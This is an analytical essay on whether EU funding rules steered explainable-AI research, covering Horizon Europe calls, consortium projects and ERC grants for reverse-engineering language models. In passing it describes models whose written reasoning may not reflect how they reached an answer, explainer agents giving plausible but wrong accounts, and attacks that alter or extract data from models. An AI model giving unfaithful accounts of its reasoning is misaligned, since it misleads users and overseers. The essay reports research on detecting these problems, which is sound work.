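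The Commission wanted AI systems to provide "adequate, meaningful and complete explanations when relevant, or insights into causality". The requirements that explanations be meaningful and complete conflict. A complete account of why a large network refused a loan might run to millions of calculations, and the Court of Justice held a few months later that even a complex formula is not intelligible enough for a customer. An explanation that is meaningful to a customer will leave almost everything out. The Commission did not say which quality should take priority. "Insights into causality" fairly describes what reverse engineers learn by switching off units in a network and observing the result.

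The suggested methods fall into four groups:

- ways of training models, such as learning from unlabelled data, reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on new examples;
- hybrids of learning with explicit knowledge and reasoning, which TAILOR had promoted, and designs inspired by nature;
- models that keep learning while in use;
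- models that handle several kinds of data, or speech and text in many languages.

The list leaves out reverse engineering, along with surrogate models, counterfactuals and every other way of explaining a finished model. Nearly everything on it is a way of building a model. The Commission took a broad sample of current machine learning and added that it should serve "improved robustness and explainability". If the list steered anyone, it steered them towards new kinds of model rather than explanations for customers.

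The Commission also accepted "an acceptable loss in accuracy and efficiency" in return for robustness and explainability. This assumes that a model has to change to become explainable, as it does when a bank replaces its network with a points table. Reverse-engineering a network leaves it unchanged and causes no such loss, so the allowance would have neither helped nor disadvantaged researchers doing that work.

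The Commission had left room for a proposal on reverse engineering neural networks, but applicants would have had to show how to make an account of a network's internals meaningful to users, find sectors in which to demonstrate it, and reach technology readiness level 4 or 5. They could have proposed a tool that warns a doctor when the part of a language model that retrieves known facts is inactive and the answer is probably invented. Such a tool would have fit the Commission's wish for systems that indicate "when the limits of operation have been reached", but it would have depended on research that had not yet been done.

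The topic had a partly economic motive. In the copy of the programme on DevelopmentAid, it falls under the heading "Leadership in AI based on trust", whose objective is "to ensure autonomy for Europe in AI". The Commission wanted technologies that industries and citizens would trust enough to buy and use. Giving users reasons for a system's outputs helps with that directly, and a better scientific understanding of neural networks helps eventually.

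### Full marks or nothing

According to the evaluation results on Ideal-ist, five of the 131 proposals were ineligible and 92 passed the thresholds. Those 92 asked for €673 million, about 45 times the budget. The Commission chose three for funding and put one on a reserve list. Each proposal could be up to 45 pages long, so the experts may have had nearly 6,000 pages to read.

The funding threshold was 15 out of 15. At least ten proposals that scored 14 or more were neither funded nor put on the reserve list. The independent observers rated the evaluation "very good" and found it fair, and there is no reason to doubt them. But no panel can reliably tell a proposal worth 15 from one worth 14.5, so luck must have played a large part in the selection.

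This bears on whether the calls steered research. An expert who admired a plan to study a language model's internal workings, but doubted that it would benefit users within three years, could reasonably deduct half a point for impact, which was enough to deny the proposal funding. Although the passing mark was 10, in practice there was no room for proposals that only partly fit the call.

The same threshold removed 88 other proposals that had passed, most of them presumably unrelated to reverse engineering. The published results list scores and sums but not the subjects of the rejected proposals, so they do not show whether reverse engineers applied and lost or never applied.

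### AIXPERT: an agent to do the explaining

CORDIS lists four projects on these subjects under the 2024 call: AIXPERT, TRUMAN, TURING and RobustifAI. The call also covered other topics, but these four are probably the three chosen proposals and the one in reserve, because their subjects match and several have partners from Canada and India, with which the Commission had encouraged cooperation. Karlstad University's *New research project on trustworthy and human-centric AI* (2025) describes TRUMAN as one of three projects that share €21.4 million. If those three are the chosen proposals, the Commission spent more than the €15 million it had announced.

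Of the four, only AIXPERT is mainly about explanation. It runs from June 2025 to May 2028, according to ILSP's *AIXPERT*, a page from the Greek institute that leads it. The consortium is building a platform of AI agents, programs that can pursue a task in several steps, to go around an existing AI model and explain it. CORDIS describes three layers:

1. The Agent-World Interface Layer defines the agents, coordinates them and connects them to sources of knowledge.
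2. The Dialogue Mediation Layer controls the conversations between users and agents, and among the agents.
3. The Cognitive Foundation Layer supplies the underlying abilities, using foundation models that handle several kinds of data.

Suppose that a company uses a model to rank job applicants, and a recruiter wants to know why a promising candidate came ninth. She types her question, and the dialogue layer passes it to an agent. That agent might consult the job description and the candidate's CV, ask a second agent to check the ranking model's output, and reply that the candidate has too little experience of managing projects. The recruiter can then ask what would have put the candidate in the top five. (The example is an illustration; recruitment is one of the five areas in which the consortium will test the platform, with healthcare, manufacturing, educational robots and the creative industries.)

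The design is "architecture-agnostic", meaning that it should work with a model of any structure. This is convenient for a company that buys its software from someone else. It also means that AIXPERT, like LORE, cannot depend on the internals of a particular network. If the candidate really dropped to ninth because of a two-year gap in his CV, the recruiter will have received a well-written but wrong answer.

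The risk is greater than with LORE because the consortium plans to use generative AI to produce the explanations, and the Commission itself warns that such models sometimes make things up. A decision tree that misdescribes a network is at least fixed, so someone can test it, whereas an agent may give a different explanation each time and make each one sound convincing.

The agent can test its explanation in the same way as the bank's counterfactuals, by adding project experience to the CV, running the ranking again and checking whether the candidate moves up. If he does not, the agent should withdraw the explanation. The consortium has also promised a framework for assessing trustworthiness, and such tests would fit naturally there. The foundation layer is to use "explainable" foundation models, so some of the partners may have to work on the models themselves.

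The results so far are early. CORDIS's *An agentic, multi-layer, GenAI-powered backbone to make an AI system explainable* lists three public documents: a review of current explanation and transparency methods, an analysis of users' requirements with plans for the trials, and a handbook on designing explainable systems for users. Starting with users' needs is sensible for a conversational product. Martel (2025), the partner in charge of communication, expects to present the findings to policymakers, recruiters, doctors and the music industry as well as to AI experts.

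### Three projects on robustness

The other three consortia took up the robustness half of the topic, and mean something different by explanation, where they mention it at all.

According to CORDIS's *Building secure and fair AI systems for industry and beyond*, the TRUMAN consortium will develop defences against attacks on large language models, models that keep learning, and knowledge graphs, which store facts as networks of linked items. An attacker might alter a self-driving car's model so that it misreads traffic lights, or extract personal data from a model's training examples. Karlstad University will explain the technology and its risks to users. A patient might learn, for example, that a hospital's model could leak details of her record and what the hospital does to prevent it. This would help her decide whether to share her data, but it would not explain the model's decisions, such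 as why it put her in a high-risk group.

The TURING consortium is training foundation models to imitate physical processes such as weather and turbulence, for use in nuclear energy, particle physics and meteorology. In the CORDIS summary, *AI models for scientific and engineering applications*, the applicants group bias, ethical problems and poor accuracy on unfamiliar tasks as "issues of robustness", which helps fit a physics project to the call. HaDEA's account presents the treatment of uncertainty as a precondition for interpretable results. A margin of error, such as 20 millimetres of rain give or take 15, makes a forecast easier to use and indicates how far to trust it, but does not explain how the model produced it.

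TURING's applicants also promised to comply with the EU's AI Act, and the Karlstad researchers intend to follow it too. Neither group proposes to study what the Act requires people to explain, as Giannotti did with the GDPR.

RobustifAI, led from Liverpool, has 18 partners and a budget of about €9 million. Its CORDIS summary distinguishes technical, operational and user robustness. The consortium wants to build human needs into neural networks, combine the networks with symbolic techniques, and make the systems adapt when their surroundings or users change. This involves changing a generative model's internals, and the partners may well need to understand some of them to do so, but they present the work as engineering. Their use of symbolic methods closely follows the Commission's suggestions.

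According to HaDEA, AIXPERT and HumAIne work on explanations for users, FAITH on assessment, TRUMAN on security, and EXTRA-BRAIN and TURING on new kinds of model. None of its six descriptions mentions working out how an existing large model computes its outputs. The descriptions are only a few sentences each and can easily miss the work of one partner among twenty, so they are better evidence of each consortium's main purpose than of everything it did. If the Commission's topics drew researchers away from reverse engineering, most of these consortia worked on robustness, efficiency and new designs rather than explanations for users.

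### After 2024

In 2025 the Commission's interest moved further towards general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. One of its topics that year was *Enhanced Learning Strategies for General Purpose AI*. The topic's title does not mention explanation, but one winning proposal was for "Continual, Explainable, and Embodied" general-purpose AI, according to the *CEREBRA-AI project bid*, a page from a research network on AI in medicine. Several of the network's members joined the consortium.

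CEREBRA-AI is meant to combine reasoning, lifelong learning, control of physical devices and "built-in compliance" in one system. Simula, a partner in Norway, gives the targets in *CEREBRA-AI* as performance gains of at least 20% and readiness level 5, with demonstrations in healthcare, transport, energy, environment and manufacturing. As with EXTRA-BRAIN, the applicants used the word "explainable" without taking it from the topic's title. By this time, European consortia were describing good AI systems as "explainable" as well as "trustworthy" and "human-centric".

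The Commission adopted its work programme for 2026 and 2027 on 11 December 2025. It provides €14 billion in total, of which about €678 million is for digital topics (Ideal-ist, 2025). The 20 digital topics in 2026 and 13 in 2027 cover AI, data, robotics, chips and quantum technology, and still include "trustworthy AI".

EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 307m artificial intelligence and related technologies calls* (2026) describes the first two calls, which closed in April 2026. The larger, worth €221.8 million, covered trustworthy AI services, data services, Europe's strategic autonomy, robotics, quantum technology and virtual worlds. The other offered €85.5 million for subjects including the next generation of AI agents, robots for industry, and new materials for sensors.

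An agent's behaviour is harder to explain than a single decision, such as a bank's model assessing one applicant. An agent that arranges a company's deliveries may take several hundred steps, each depending on the last, and a customer whose parcel went astray needs to know which step went wrong. A record of the steps would often be enough for the customer, but an engineer trying to prevent a repeat may also need to know why the agent took that step, which the record might not reveal.

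Separately, the Commission set aside €90 million for a call on AI in science, six times the announced budget of *Explainable and Robust AI*. The money will fund networks of leading laboratories, automated laboratories that speed up discovery, and the training of doctoral students, as part of an initiative called the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). The call is meant to support science done with AI, not the study of AI models themselves. But studying a model can also advance science, so biologists have as much reason as regulators to fund it. For example, if a network predicts which molecules will kill a bacterium and chemists cannot see why, reverse-engineering it may reveal a chemical rule that nobody knew.

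Neither Ideal-ist's overview nor EUbusiness's article mentions explainability or interpretability among the subjects. This is only weak evidence that the Commission has lost interest, because such summaries are based on headings, and in 2022 the Commission put its explainability requirement deep in the text of a topic called *AI for human empowerment*.

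## 2024 to 2026: European Research Council grants for reverse-engineering language models

In 2024, the ERC awarded a Starting Grant to Yonatan Belinkov, a computer scientist at the Technion in Haifa, for Control-LM, a project to reverse-engineer language models. At the time, the Commission was asking consortia for explanations that are meaningful to the user. Israel is not an EU member, but its researchers can compete for ERC grants because it is associated with Horizon Europe.

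In the project summary, CORDIS's *Interpreting and controlling large language models*, Belinkov argues that people who want to control AI systems must "first understand how they work". He names the usual faults of language models (bias, out-of-date information, invented facts, bad reasoning) and sets four objectives:

1. Find out how models store and recall information, and develop ways to update and repair it.
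2. Find out how models reason and simulate, and repair problems that come from alignment, the later training that teaches a model to behave as people want.
3. Study how training gives rise to these mechanisms, and control it more finely.
4. Establish a standard benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, so that researchers can compare their methods.

Giannotti had promised to compare her results with the GDPR, but Belinkov mentions neither the law nor the person affected by a decision. His wording is closest to the Commission's when he hopes for "safe, beneficial, and responsible adoption" of language models.

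The ERC funded 494 Starting Grants in 2024, about 11% of applications, for a total of €780 million, or an average of about €1.6 million each (Technion, 2024). Control-LM probably received a similar amount. A consortium under *Explainable and Robust AI* could expect more than four times as much, but had to divide it among many partners.

In the same round, the ERC funded Yaniv Romano, Belinkov's colleague at the Technion, whose approach is nearly the opposite. He wants to build safeguards that can be added to any black-box model and put reliable statistical limits on its errors, without anyone having to understand the model.

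Belinkov had funding for this work before his ERC grant. Technion's *Prestigious Grant Awarded to Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* (2023) describes an award from Open Philanthropy, an American funder, to him and David Bau of Northeastern University for research on "interpretable control" of AI. As with the Pisa group, the ERC funded him to do much more of the work he had already chosen.

### Erasing one step of reasoning

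Many chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. The model may have reached its answer in some other way, though the text looks like an ideal explanation for users because it is in plain language and comes from the model itself.

Control-LM helped to fund *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025), which tests whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. In earlier tests, researchers altered the written reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. Tutek and colleagues objected that deleting a fact from the text does not delete it from the model's weights, so the model can often fill the gap. They therefore removed the information from the weights.

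Suppose that a multiple-choice question asks which of four objects a magnet attracts, and the model chooses the iron nail. Its written reasoning has three sentences: magnets attract some metals, iron is one of them, and the nail is made of iron. (The example is invented.) The test goes like this:

1. The researchers ask for an answer without any written reasoning, and record the probability that the model gives to it.
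2. They have the model write out its reasoning, and split the text into sentences.
3. They take one sentence, such as "iron is one of them", and train the model for five rounds to make that sentence less likely. A penalty keeps the model's other outputs close to what they were. The training changes only one block of weights in each layer, where earlier studies had found that models store facts.
4. They ask the question again, still without written reasoning. If the model now picks a different object, they count the sentence as faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model really reached its answer.
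5. They go back to the original model and repeat the procedure with the next sentence.

If erasing any one sentence changes the answer, the whole chain counts as faithful. Each sentence also gets a finer score, equal to the fall in the probability of the original answer. If erasing the sentence about iron lowers the probability of "nail" from 80% to 30%, the sentence scores 0.5.

The answer might also change because the training damaged the model, so Tutek and colleagues ran three checks. The first measures how much of the sentence's probability the training removed:

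efficacy = (probability before − probability after) / probability before

The second is the share of 20 other questions from the same set whose answers do not change. The third is the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam. In the larger of two Llama models, the training lowered the probability of the target sentence on school science questions by 43% on average, while 98.3% of the other answers stayed the same and the exam score went from 63.9 to 63.8. On questions about sport, the probability fell by only 21%. The researchers did not want the probability to fall to zero, because a model that can no longer produce an ordinary sentence has probably lost more than one fact.

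They tested this on four fairly small open models and four sets of up to 250 multiple-choice questions each. Erasing a single sentence often changed the answer. When the altered models wrote out their reasoning again, it also supported different answers, which suggests that the erasure affected more than the choice of a letter.

If the model's answer changes after the information is erased, that is good evidence that its written reasoning was faithful. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the researchers may have failed to erase the information, the model may have had a second valid route to the same answer, or the written reasoning may have been unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound on how often the reasoning is faithful.

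A changed answer shows that the model needed the information in the sentence, but not that it went through the sentences in order. A model that simply remembers that magnets pick up nails might also stop giving this answer after training that discourages it from linking iron with magnets.

The test also works only on some questions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which reuses it, applies it only to questions that the model answers the same way with and without written reasoning. This excludes questions where written reasoning changed the answer, which are the ones where a user would most want to know whether the reasoning is real.

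In a further study, the sentences that most influenced the model's answer did not seem especially plausible to people as reasons for it. This is a problem for judging explanations by asking users, as the EU's 2020 checklist does, because users could be satisfied with a chain of thought that had little to do with the answer.

The method changes a model's weights without determining what each one does, so it is only partly reverse engineering. Control-LM's fourth objective is closer to full reverse engineering.

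### A benchmark for taking models apart

Researchers who reverse-engineer models have tended to test each new method in their own way, which makes it hard to tell whether the methods are improving. The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a common test, with four tasks and a public leaderboard for each of its two parts.

The benchmark came partly out of Control-LM. It fulfils the project's fourth objective, the paper credits the original idea to Belinkov alone, and seven of its 23 authors were at the Technion. But the paper lists the ERC grant as one of about a dozen funding sources, alongside Open Philanthropy, Google, Apple and an OpenAI programme. The benchmark was released in April 2025, seven months after the Technion announced the grant, so work on it probably began before the ERC's money arrived.

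The first part of the benchmark is about circuits. A circuit is a small set of a model's components, and the connections between them, that does a particular job. One job is to complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit, the researchers leave it alone and replace the activations everywhere else with those from a different sentence. If the model still prefers "Mary", the circuit contains most of what the job needs. They score this as:

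faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

Each term is the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one when only the circuit, none of the components, or all of them are working. In an invented example where the preference is 3 with only the circuit, 0 with no components and 4 with all of them, the faithfulness is 0.75.

Any circuit will do well if it is big enough, so Mueller and colleagues measured faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and calculated its average distance from 1. On the Mary and John task in a Llama model, that distance was 0.74 for random circuits and 0.01 for the best methods. On harder school science questions, it was 0.18 for the best method. Methods can therefore find the parts that matter, at least for short tasks with one-word answers.

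The second part addresses the harder question of whether a particular set of activations represents a particular idea. For example, people learn at school to work out 17 + 25 by adding 7 and 5, writing down 2 and carrying 1, which gives 42. If a model does the same, some of its activations should represent the carried 1. Nothing is carried in 30 + 47, so a researcher who thinks she has found the right activations can copy their values from the model's work on 30 + 47 into its work on 17 + 25. If she is right, the model should leave out the carried 1 and answer 32.

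The table gives the percentage of such swaps that had the predicted result, averaged over the model's layers. The first column of numbers is for a different idea, the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

| Where the researchers looked | Answer position, Llama | Carried 1, Llama | Carried 1, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned from the hypothesis (DAS) | 74 | 54 | 31 |
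| Selected single activations | 69 | 47 | 33 |
| Selected features from a sparse autoencoder | 55 | 38 | 32 |
| All the activations at one place | 47 | 35 | 29 |

The best method, distributed alignment search (DAS), has an advantage because it learns which combinations of activations to swap by training on the hypothesis itself. Sparse autoencoders, which have been very popular, don't have this advantage. They rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, in the hope that each feature will mean something to a person. In this comparison, they did no better than picking out ordinary activations.

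Nobody convincingly found the carried 1. Mueller and colleagues call the Gemma results chance level and see only faint signs of success for Llama. The models may add in some way that people do not, without carrying, or they may carry but store the 1 in a form that these methods cannot detect. *MIB* also leaves out every question that the model gets wrong. This makes the tests cleaner, but it means they cannot yet explain errors, which Control-LM was meant to repair.

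Other researchers have used the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition built on it. Combining several methods helped to find circuits. Methods that allow for more complicated, non-linear codes were substantially better at locating ideas than the original ones, which fits the suspicion that the first methods looked for ideas in too simple a form.

Belinkov's laboratory has also used circuits to improve a model. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) asked why models that handle both text and pictures are worse at counting objects in a photograph than at counting words in a list. They compared the circuits for five tasks in three models and found that the text and picture versions shared only 18% of their components on average. Activations for a picture came to resemble those for the equivalent text only in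 the late layers, too late for the rest of the calculation to use them. Copying the late picture activations back into earlier layers closed about a third of the accuracy gap without any training. Belinkov has several funders, so this result is better evidence of what his laboratory can do than of what ERC funding made possible.

### Other grants on how models work

The EU has also funded this kind of research outside Control-LM. An ERC grant under Horizon 2020 supported *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025), a study of the different mechanisms that make language models repeat themselves. The EU project LorAI ("Low Resource Artificial Intelligence") paid for part of the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), and some of the challenge's test data was generated using computing time in Slovakia financed by the EU's recovery fund.

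The ERC has since funded more researchers who study how language models work or how to make them safe. The table groups some of these grants by main subject, with titles taken from the ERC's *ERC Starting Grants 2025 List of Principal Investigators* (2025) and *ERC Starting Grants 2026 List of Principal Investigators* (2026).

| Grant | Researcher and host | Round | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
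| Control-LM | Yonatan Belinkov, Technion | 2024 | Internals of language models |
| GDLNeuralArt | Haggai Maron, Technion | 2026 | Internals of trained networks |
| CoGenT | Ryan Cotterell, ETH Zurich | 2026 | Theory of transformers |
| REALM | Michael Hahn, Saarland University | 2026 | Theory of reasoning in language models |
| AGI-Safety | Yisroel Mirsky, Ben-Gurion University | 2025 | Safety mechanisms |
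| Privacy4FMs | Franziska Boenisch, CISPA | 2025 | Privacy of foundation models |

The sorting relies on titles for four of the six grants, all except Control-LM and REALM. Titles are a rough guide, as with EXTRA-BRAIN. "Safety Mechanisms for Artificial General Intelligence", for instance, could cover anything from monitoring a model's activations to blocking its access to other computers.

GDLNeuralArt is the closest project to reverse engineering after Control-LM. Its full title refers to "symmetry-aware learning" from the weights, internal representations and gradients of trained models, so Maron seems to want programs that learn to read other networks. Symmetry is an obstacle because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, rearranges the weights without changing the network's behaviour. A program that reads weights has to recognise both versions as the same network.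 Such a program might be able to detect a fault in a model for an auditor, but it would probably be a neural network too, so it would also need explaining.

Cotterell's project is titled "Understanding Computation and Generalization in Transformer-based Language Models". A transformer is the type of network behind nearly all current chatbots. Theorists study what a transformer of a given size can compute, while reverse engineers study what a particular trained transformer does compute. The two kinds of work help each other. For example, theorists can rule out procedures that a model could not carry out, so reverse engineers don't need to search for them.

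Hahn's project is also theoretical. Saarland University's *ERC Starting Grant* (2026) reports an award of €1.5 million over five years. Hahn wants to know why models lose track of events that depend on one another, as in a staff rota that has to fit delivery dates and production steps. He focuses on inductive bias, the built-in assumptions that let a learning program generalize beyond its examples. He plans to develop a theory of how training conditions affect a model's reasoning that could predict errors before they happen. He hopes to "help pave the way for trustworthy AI", a phrase that the call for this grant did not require.

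The ERC awarded 421 Starting Grants in 2026, of which 22 were in computer science. These three, which study how trained networks or language models work, make up about one in seven of the 22. None of the 22 has a title about explaining decisions to people.

The awards for established researchers seem further from the subject. The European Research Council's *ERC Advanced Grants 2025 List of Principal Investigators* (2026) includes Paolo Papotti's project at EURECOM in France on a "logic-grounded" type of language model for databases, and Francis Bach's project at INRIA on graphical models, which represent how variables depend on one another. Both sound like ways of building better models. Papotti's mixture of logic and learning would have suited TAILOR.

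### Two billion euros, sorted afterwards

These grants are a tiny share of the ERC's spending on AI. The European Research Council's *Frontier research for Artificial Intelligence* counts 1,048 projects between 2007 and 2022 that develop, use or study AI, with budgets totalling about €2 billion. They make up about 7% of everything the ERC funded in those years. The share was above 10% every year from 2015 and reached nearly 15% in 2021.

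This total includes biologists who use AI to sort images of cells and sociologists who study its effects on work, as well as people who study AI itself. *New report highlights ERC funding on AI research* (2024), a notice about the analysis, mentions 238 projects on health and 219 on the green transition. The count stops in 2022, so it excludes Control-LM and every grant in the table above.

The ERC tells policymakers that these projects help the EU become a leader in "human-centric and trustworthy AI". This description may be accurate, but the ERC added it after awarding the grants, so it isn't evidence that the policy produced the research.

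In March 2026, the ERC published a report on 238 health projects with a total budget of €450 million. Its announcement, *ERC report shows frontier AI research can help deliver EU rules* (2026), presents the projects as support for carrying out the AI Act, which treats most medical AI software as high-risk. The ERC had selected all the projects in calls up to 2022, before the Act took effect in August 2024.

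Nascimento, El Mjiyad and colleagues (2026), who work for the agency that runs the ERC's grants, examined 59 ERC-funded projects closely and wrote up 20 as case studies in *ERC Frontier Research for Artificial Intelligence in Health*. The researchers they interviewed worried about black-box models, unclear responsibility when a patient comes to harm, a lack of rigorous trials, and the use of complex models where simpler ones would be more appropriate. For a hospital, replacing a black box with a simple model is often better than reverse-engineering it, provided the simple model is accurate enough.

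Nascimento and colleagues write that ERC researchers work "without predetermined priorities", and that the EU's ethical requirements for trustworthy AI apply to all research under Horizon Europe, including the ERC's. These requirements govern how scientists treat data and people, and leave the choice of research question to them. A researcher can therefore choose to study the activations of a public language model and will have little trouble meeting the requirements.

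Of the 59 scientists whose projects the report examined closely, 13 have also led or joined consortium projects under the Commission's calls, 21 projects in all. The same scientist may therefore propose whatever she likes to the ERC one year and write a proposal around outcomes the Commission has specified the next.

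## Whether EU requirements steered the research

The idea that the EU's trustworthy-AI requirements steered the research it paid for is a claim about cause, and a list of grants can't prove it. Three things would have to be true:

1. The requirements became conditions of funding.
2. Researchers did different work because of those conditions.
3. The different work favoured user-facing explanations and legal compliance over reverse engineering.

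The evidence gets weaker as the list goes on.

### From the guidelines into the calls

In Horizon Europe's consortium projects, the requirements clearly became conditions of funding. The plainest example is CORDIS's *Beyond the horizon*, a topic on the long-term effects of AI on society, in which the Commission calls the seven requirements the "common principle" of its AI initiatives. It asks applicants to build on the expert group's work and to take account of the AI Act, which was still a draft. The Commission also referred to policy in technical topics, where such references are less expected. In *Explainable and Robust AI*, it wanted systems "aligned with rights and obligations around the use of AI systems in Europe", according to CORDIS. Experts score proposals against the topic text, so applicants could not safely ignore such phrases.

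The research group Eticas examined the EU's funding calls from 2007 to 2020, a period that includes Horizon 2020. The European AI & Society Fund's *How Public Money is Shaping the Future Direction of AI* presents the main results. Only 30.3% of the calls related to AI mentioned trustworthiness, privacy or ethics. The Commission tended to put these subjects in separate calls, so a consortium that wanted to build a better vision system could often apply without discussing them. More than 20% of the AI calls were for technology with no clear area of application.

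The expert group published its seven requirements only in April 2019, when most of those calls had already closed, so these figures are not a fair test of the requirements. The timing also weakens the claim that the requirements steered the research. Most Horizon 2020 projects answered calls that the guidelines could not have influenced, so if those projects favoured explanations for users, they must have done so for other reasons.

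The requirements were also vague. In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) compared policy documents published since 2018 in the EU, the United States and the UK, and found that governments in all three places often worked with "coarse notions" of what an explanation is. They suggested this was partly because governments saw explanation mainly as a way of managing risk, and partly because researchers had not agreed on what makes an explanation valid. Many kinds of research can satisfy such loose requirements, including some reverse engineering.

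Business associations helped to design some of the Commission's AI calls through partnerships with it, according to *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024), the European Court of Auditors' audit of the EU's plans for AI. By the end of 2022, these calls accounted for about 15% of Horizon Europe's AI grants. The full title of *Explainable and Robust AI*, which came later, includes the name of one such partnership, on AI, data and robotics. Companies want customers to trust their products enough to buy them, so the demand for explanations that are meaningful to users may come as much from industry as from the ethics guidelines.

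### Paperwork and research

Documents that exist because of the EU's conditions are easy to find. One project on CORDIS has published a technical report on training and running AI models efficiently and a "Legal and Ethical Mapping" of the requirements for AI systems. The mapping had its own task in the work plan, so people were paid to work on it, but that does not mean the engineers trained their models differently.

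The auditors found an extreme case involving another condition, that projects plan how to exploit their results. A project on cybersecurity for self-driving cars devoted about eight pages to this in its proposal, 47 in its interim plan and 117 in its final plan, but nobody brought any of the results to market. Consortia can evidently meet a condition in great detail on paper without achieving its purpose.

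NL4XAI offers better evidence about the research itself. This EU-funded network trained doctoral students to build AI systems that explain themselves in ordinary language. Its publications on CORDIS include a paper on explaining a type of statistical model in words, one on labelling search results that might only reinforce the reader's opinion, and one by Nannini on the right to an explanation in the AI Act. All of this work is for users or about the law. But NL4XAI was a Marie Skłodowska-Curie network, and applicants to that scheme choose the subject. Applicants also choose the subject of ERC grants such as Giannotti's, which included a legal framework. Her group had published LORE in 2018, before the grant existed.

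The law can influence researchers independently of the EU's funding calls. The GDPR and the AI Act concern everyone in Europe who studies automated decisions, whoever funds their work. In 2019, a doctoral student could have found an unsolved problem in Goodman and Flaxman's dispute with Wachter and colleagues without reading about it in a work programme.

The Commission could still have steered the research, even though applicants already wanted to do this work. It can change what scientists study by persuading them to change their plans or by funding only the plans it likes. Persuasion would show up as a change of subject between a researcher's earlier papers and the funded ones, while selection would show up as a difference between the winning and losing proposals. Selection could have had a very strong effect in *Explainable and Robust AI*, where only proposals with perfect scores won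 funding, but the subjects of the losing proposals are not public.

The winners alone reveal very little. None of the summaries of the consortia that the Commission probably chose mentions working out how an existing large model computes its outputs. Suppose that the experts had no preference, and that a share p of the strongest proposals concerned reverse engineering. The chance that none of three winners would do so is:

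(1 − p)³

About one in seven of the ERC's 2026 Starting Grants in computer science concerned how trained networks or language models work. If the same share of the strongest proposals had been about reverse engineering, three unbiased choices would have a 63% chance of leaving it out. If the share were one in three, the chance would still be 30%. It would fall below 5% only if the share were nearly two-thirds, which is hard to believe.

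The direction of the difference is also not clear enough to support the claim, because most of the recent consortia worked on ordinary engineering problems such as robustness and efficiency rather than explanations for users.

### A young field, mostly outside the EU

Reverse engineering was a tiny field when researchers wrote most of the Horizon 2020 proposals. A team led by Chris Olah at OpenAI published one of its founding papers, on the circuits inside an image classifier, in March 2020, the month the Commission chose TAILOR. The survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues covered earlier methods for studying a network's internal representations, but hardly anyone could have proposed to reverse-engineer a large language model before there were any capable enough to justify the work.

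The field then grew mainly in places that EU funding does not reach. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field's unsolved problems. Of its first 21 listed authors, 17 worked for companies or independent research groups, including Apollo Research, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other four were at Harvard, MIT and two London universities. None of the 21 listed an employer in the EU. Even the British employers could not receive Horizon Europe grants for the programme's first three years, until the UK joined in 2024.

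This explanation is strong for the period up to about 2022 but becomes circular after that. If the EU has few reverse engineers now, one reason may be that its consortium calls never funded anyone to become one. Private funders built the field elsewhere within a few years, so public funding might have done the same in Europe.

### What consortium rules favour

The rules for consortia would push research towards applications even if the Commission had published nothing on ethics. *Putting money where your mouth is?* (Warso and Baumgartner, 2025) analysed the Horizon Europe projects in a dataset downloaded on 2 September 2024. The average project had 6.4 organisations and received €2.69 million. If split evenly, that is about €420,000 each, enough for one or two researchers over three or four years. A consortium like this is well suited to connecting a university's method to a company's data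 and a hospital's patients, but poorly suited to analysing the inner workings of a single neural network, which needs a few specialists working closely together.

Warso and Baumgartner also read the descriptions of the 25 best-funded projects in the programme's cluster for digital technology, industry and space. They judged that only one would develop something that could directly benefit the public, while the other 24 mostly served industry. They acknowledge that supporting industry is one of the cluster's aims, but their finding is still hard to reconcile with the idea that a human-centred philosophy dominated the spending. Explanations for users may simply have been the kind of explainability research that companies could sell.

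Funding has shifted further towards projects close to the market. Science|Business (2024) found that the average AI grant for early- or middle-stage research was 8% smaller in Horizon Europe than in Horizon 2020, while the average grant for projects close to the market was 8% larger. The European Court of Auditors then complained that AI projects in Horizon 2020 had produced fewer patent applications per euro than the programme as a whole, and concluded that the EU needed "more applied AI research that can be commercialised". If officials followed this advice, they would require higher readiness levels in the next calls, which would make it even harder for reverse engineers to apply.

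Universities also have less money and computing power than companies. In 2023, companies produced 51 notable machine learning models and universities 15, according to the European Commission's *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on our societies* (2026), a report by outside experts. The experts add that academics who work with industry have to sign heavy non-disclosure agreements. Brandizzi's undated blog post *Horizon AI Fragmentation* put the average AI project in Horizon Europe at about €3.2 million and found that nine in ten received less than €7 million, which would not pay for training a leading model.

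However, this is the weakest of the rival explanations for the neglect of reverse engineering, because researchers can reverse-engineer models that somebody else has trained. According to the same report for the Commission, 65.7% of the 149 foundation models released in 2023 were open-source, and a university could have studied any of these. Lack of access might explain why Europeans did not reverse-engineer the most capable commercial models, such as GPT-4, but it does not explain why consortia did not reverse-engineer the open ones.

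### ERC grants as a control group

Comparing ERC grants with consortium projects is the nearest thing to a controlled experiment. Both groups of researchers work under the same laws, in the same years and often at the same universities, but the Commission sets the subject only for the consortia. If its requirements steered the research, the consortia should focus more on users and compliance than ERC grantees do.

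In the first few years, ERC grants and consortium projects had similar aims. Giannotti and Toni won ERC grants for explaining decisions to people, and XMANAI's consortium planned explanations for factory staff. The two diverged in 2024, when the ERC funded Control-LM while the Commission was asking consortia for explanations meaningful to users. This fits the claim that EU requirements steered the research, but it also fits the possibility that individual researchers move into a new field faster than officials can rewrite a work programme.

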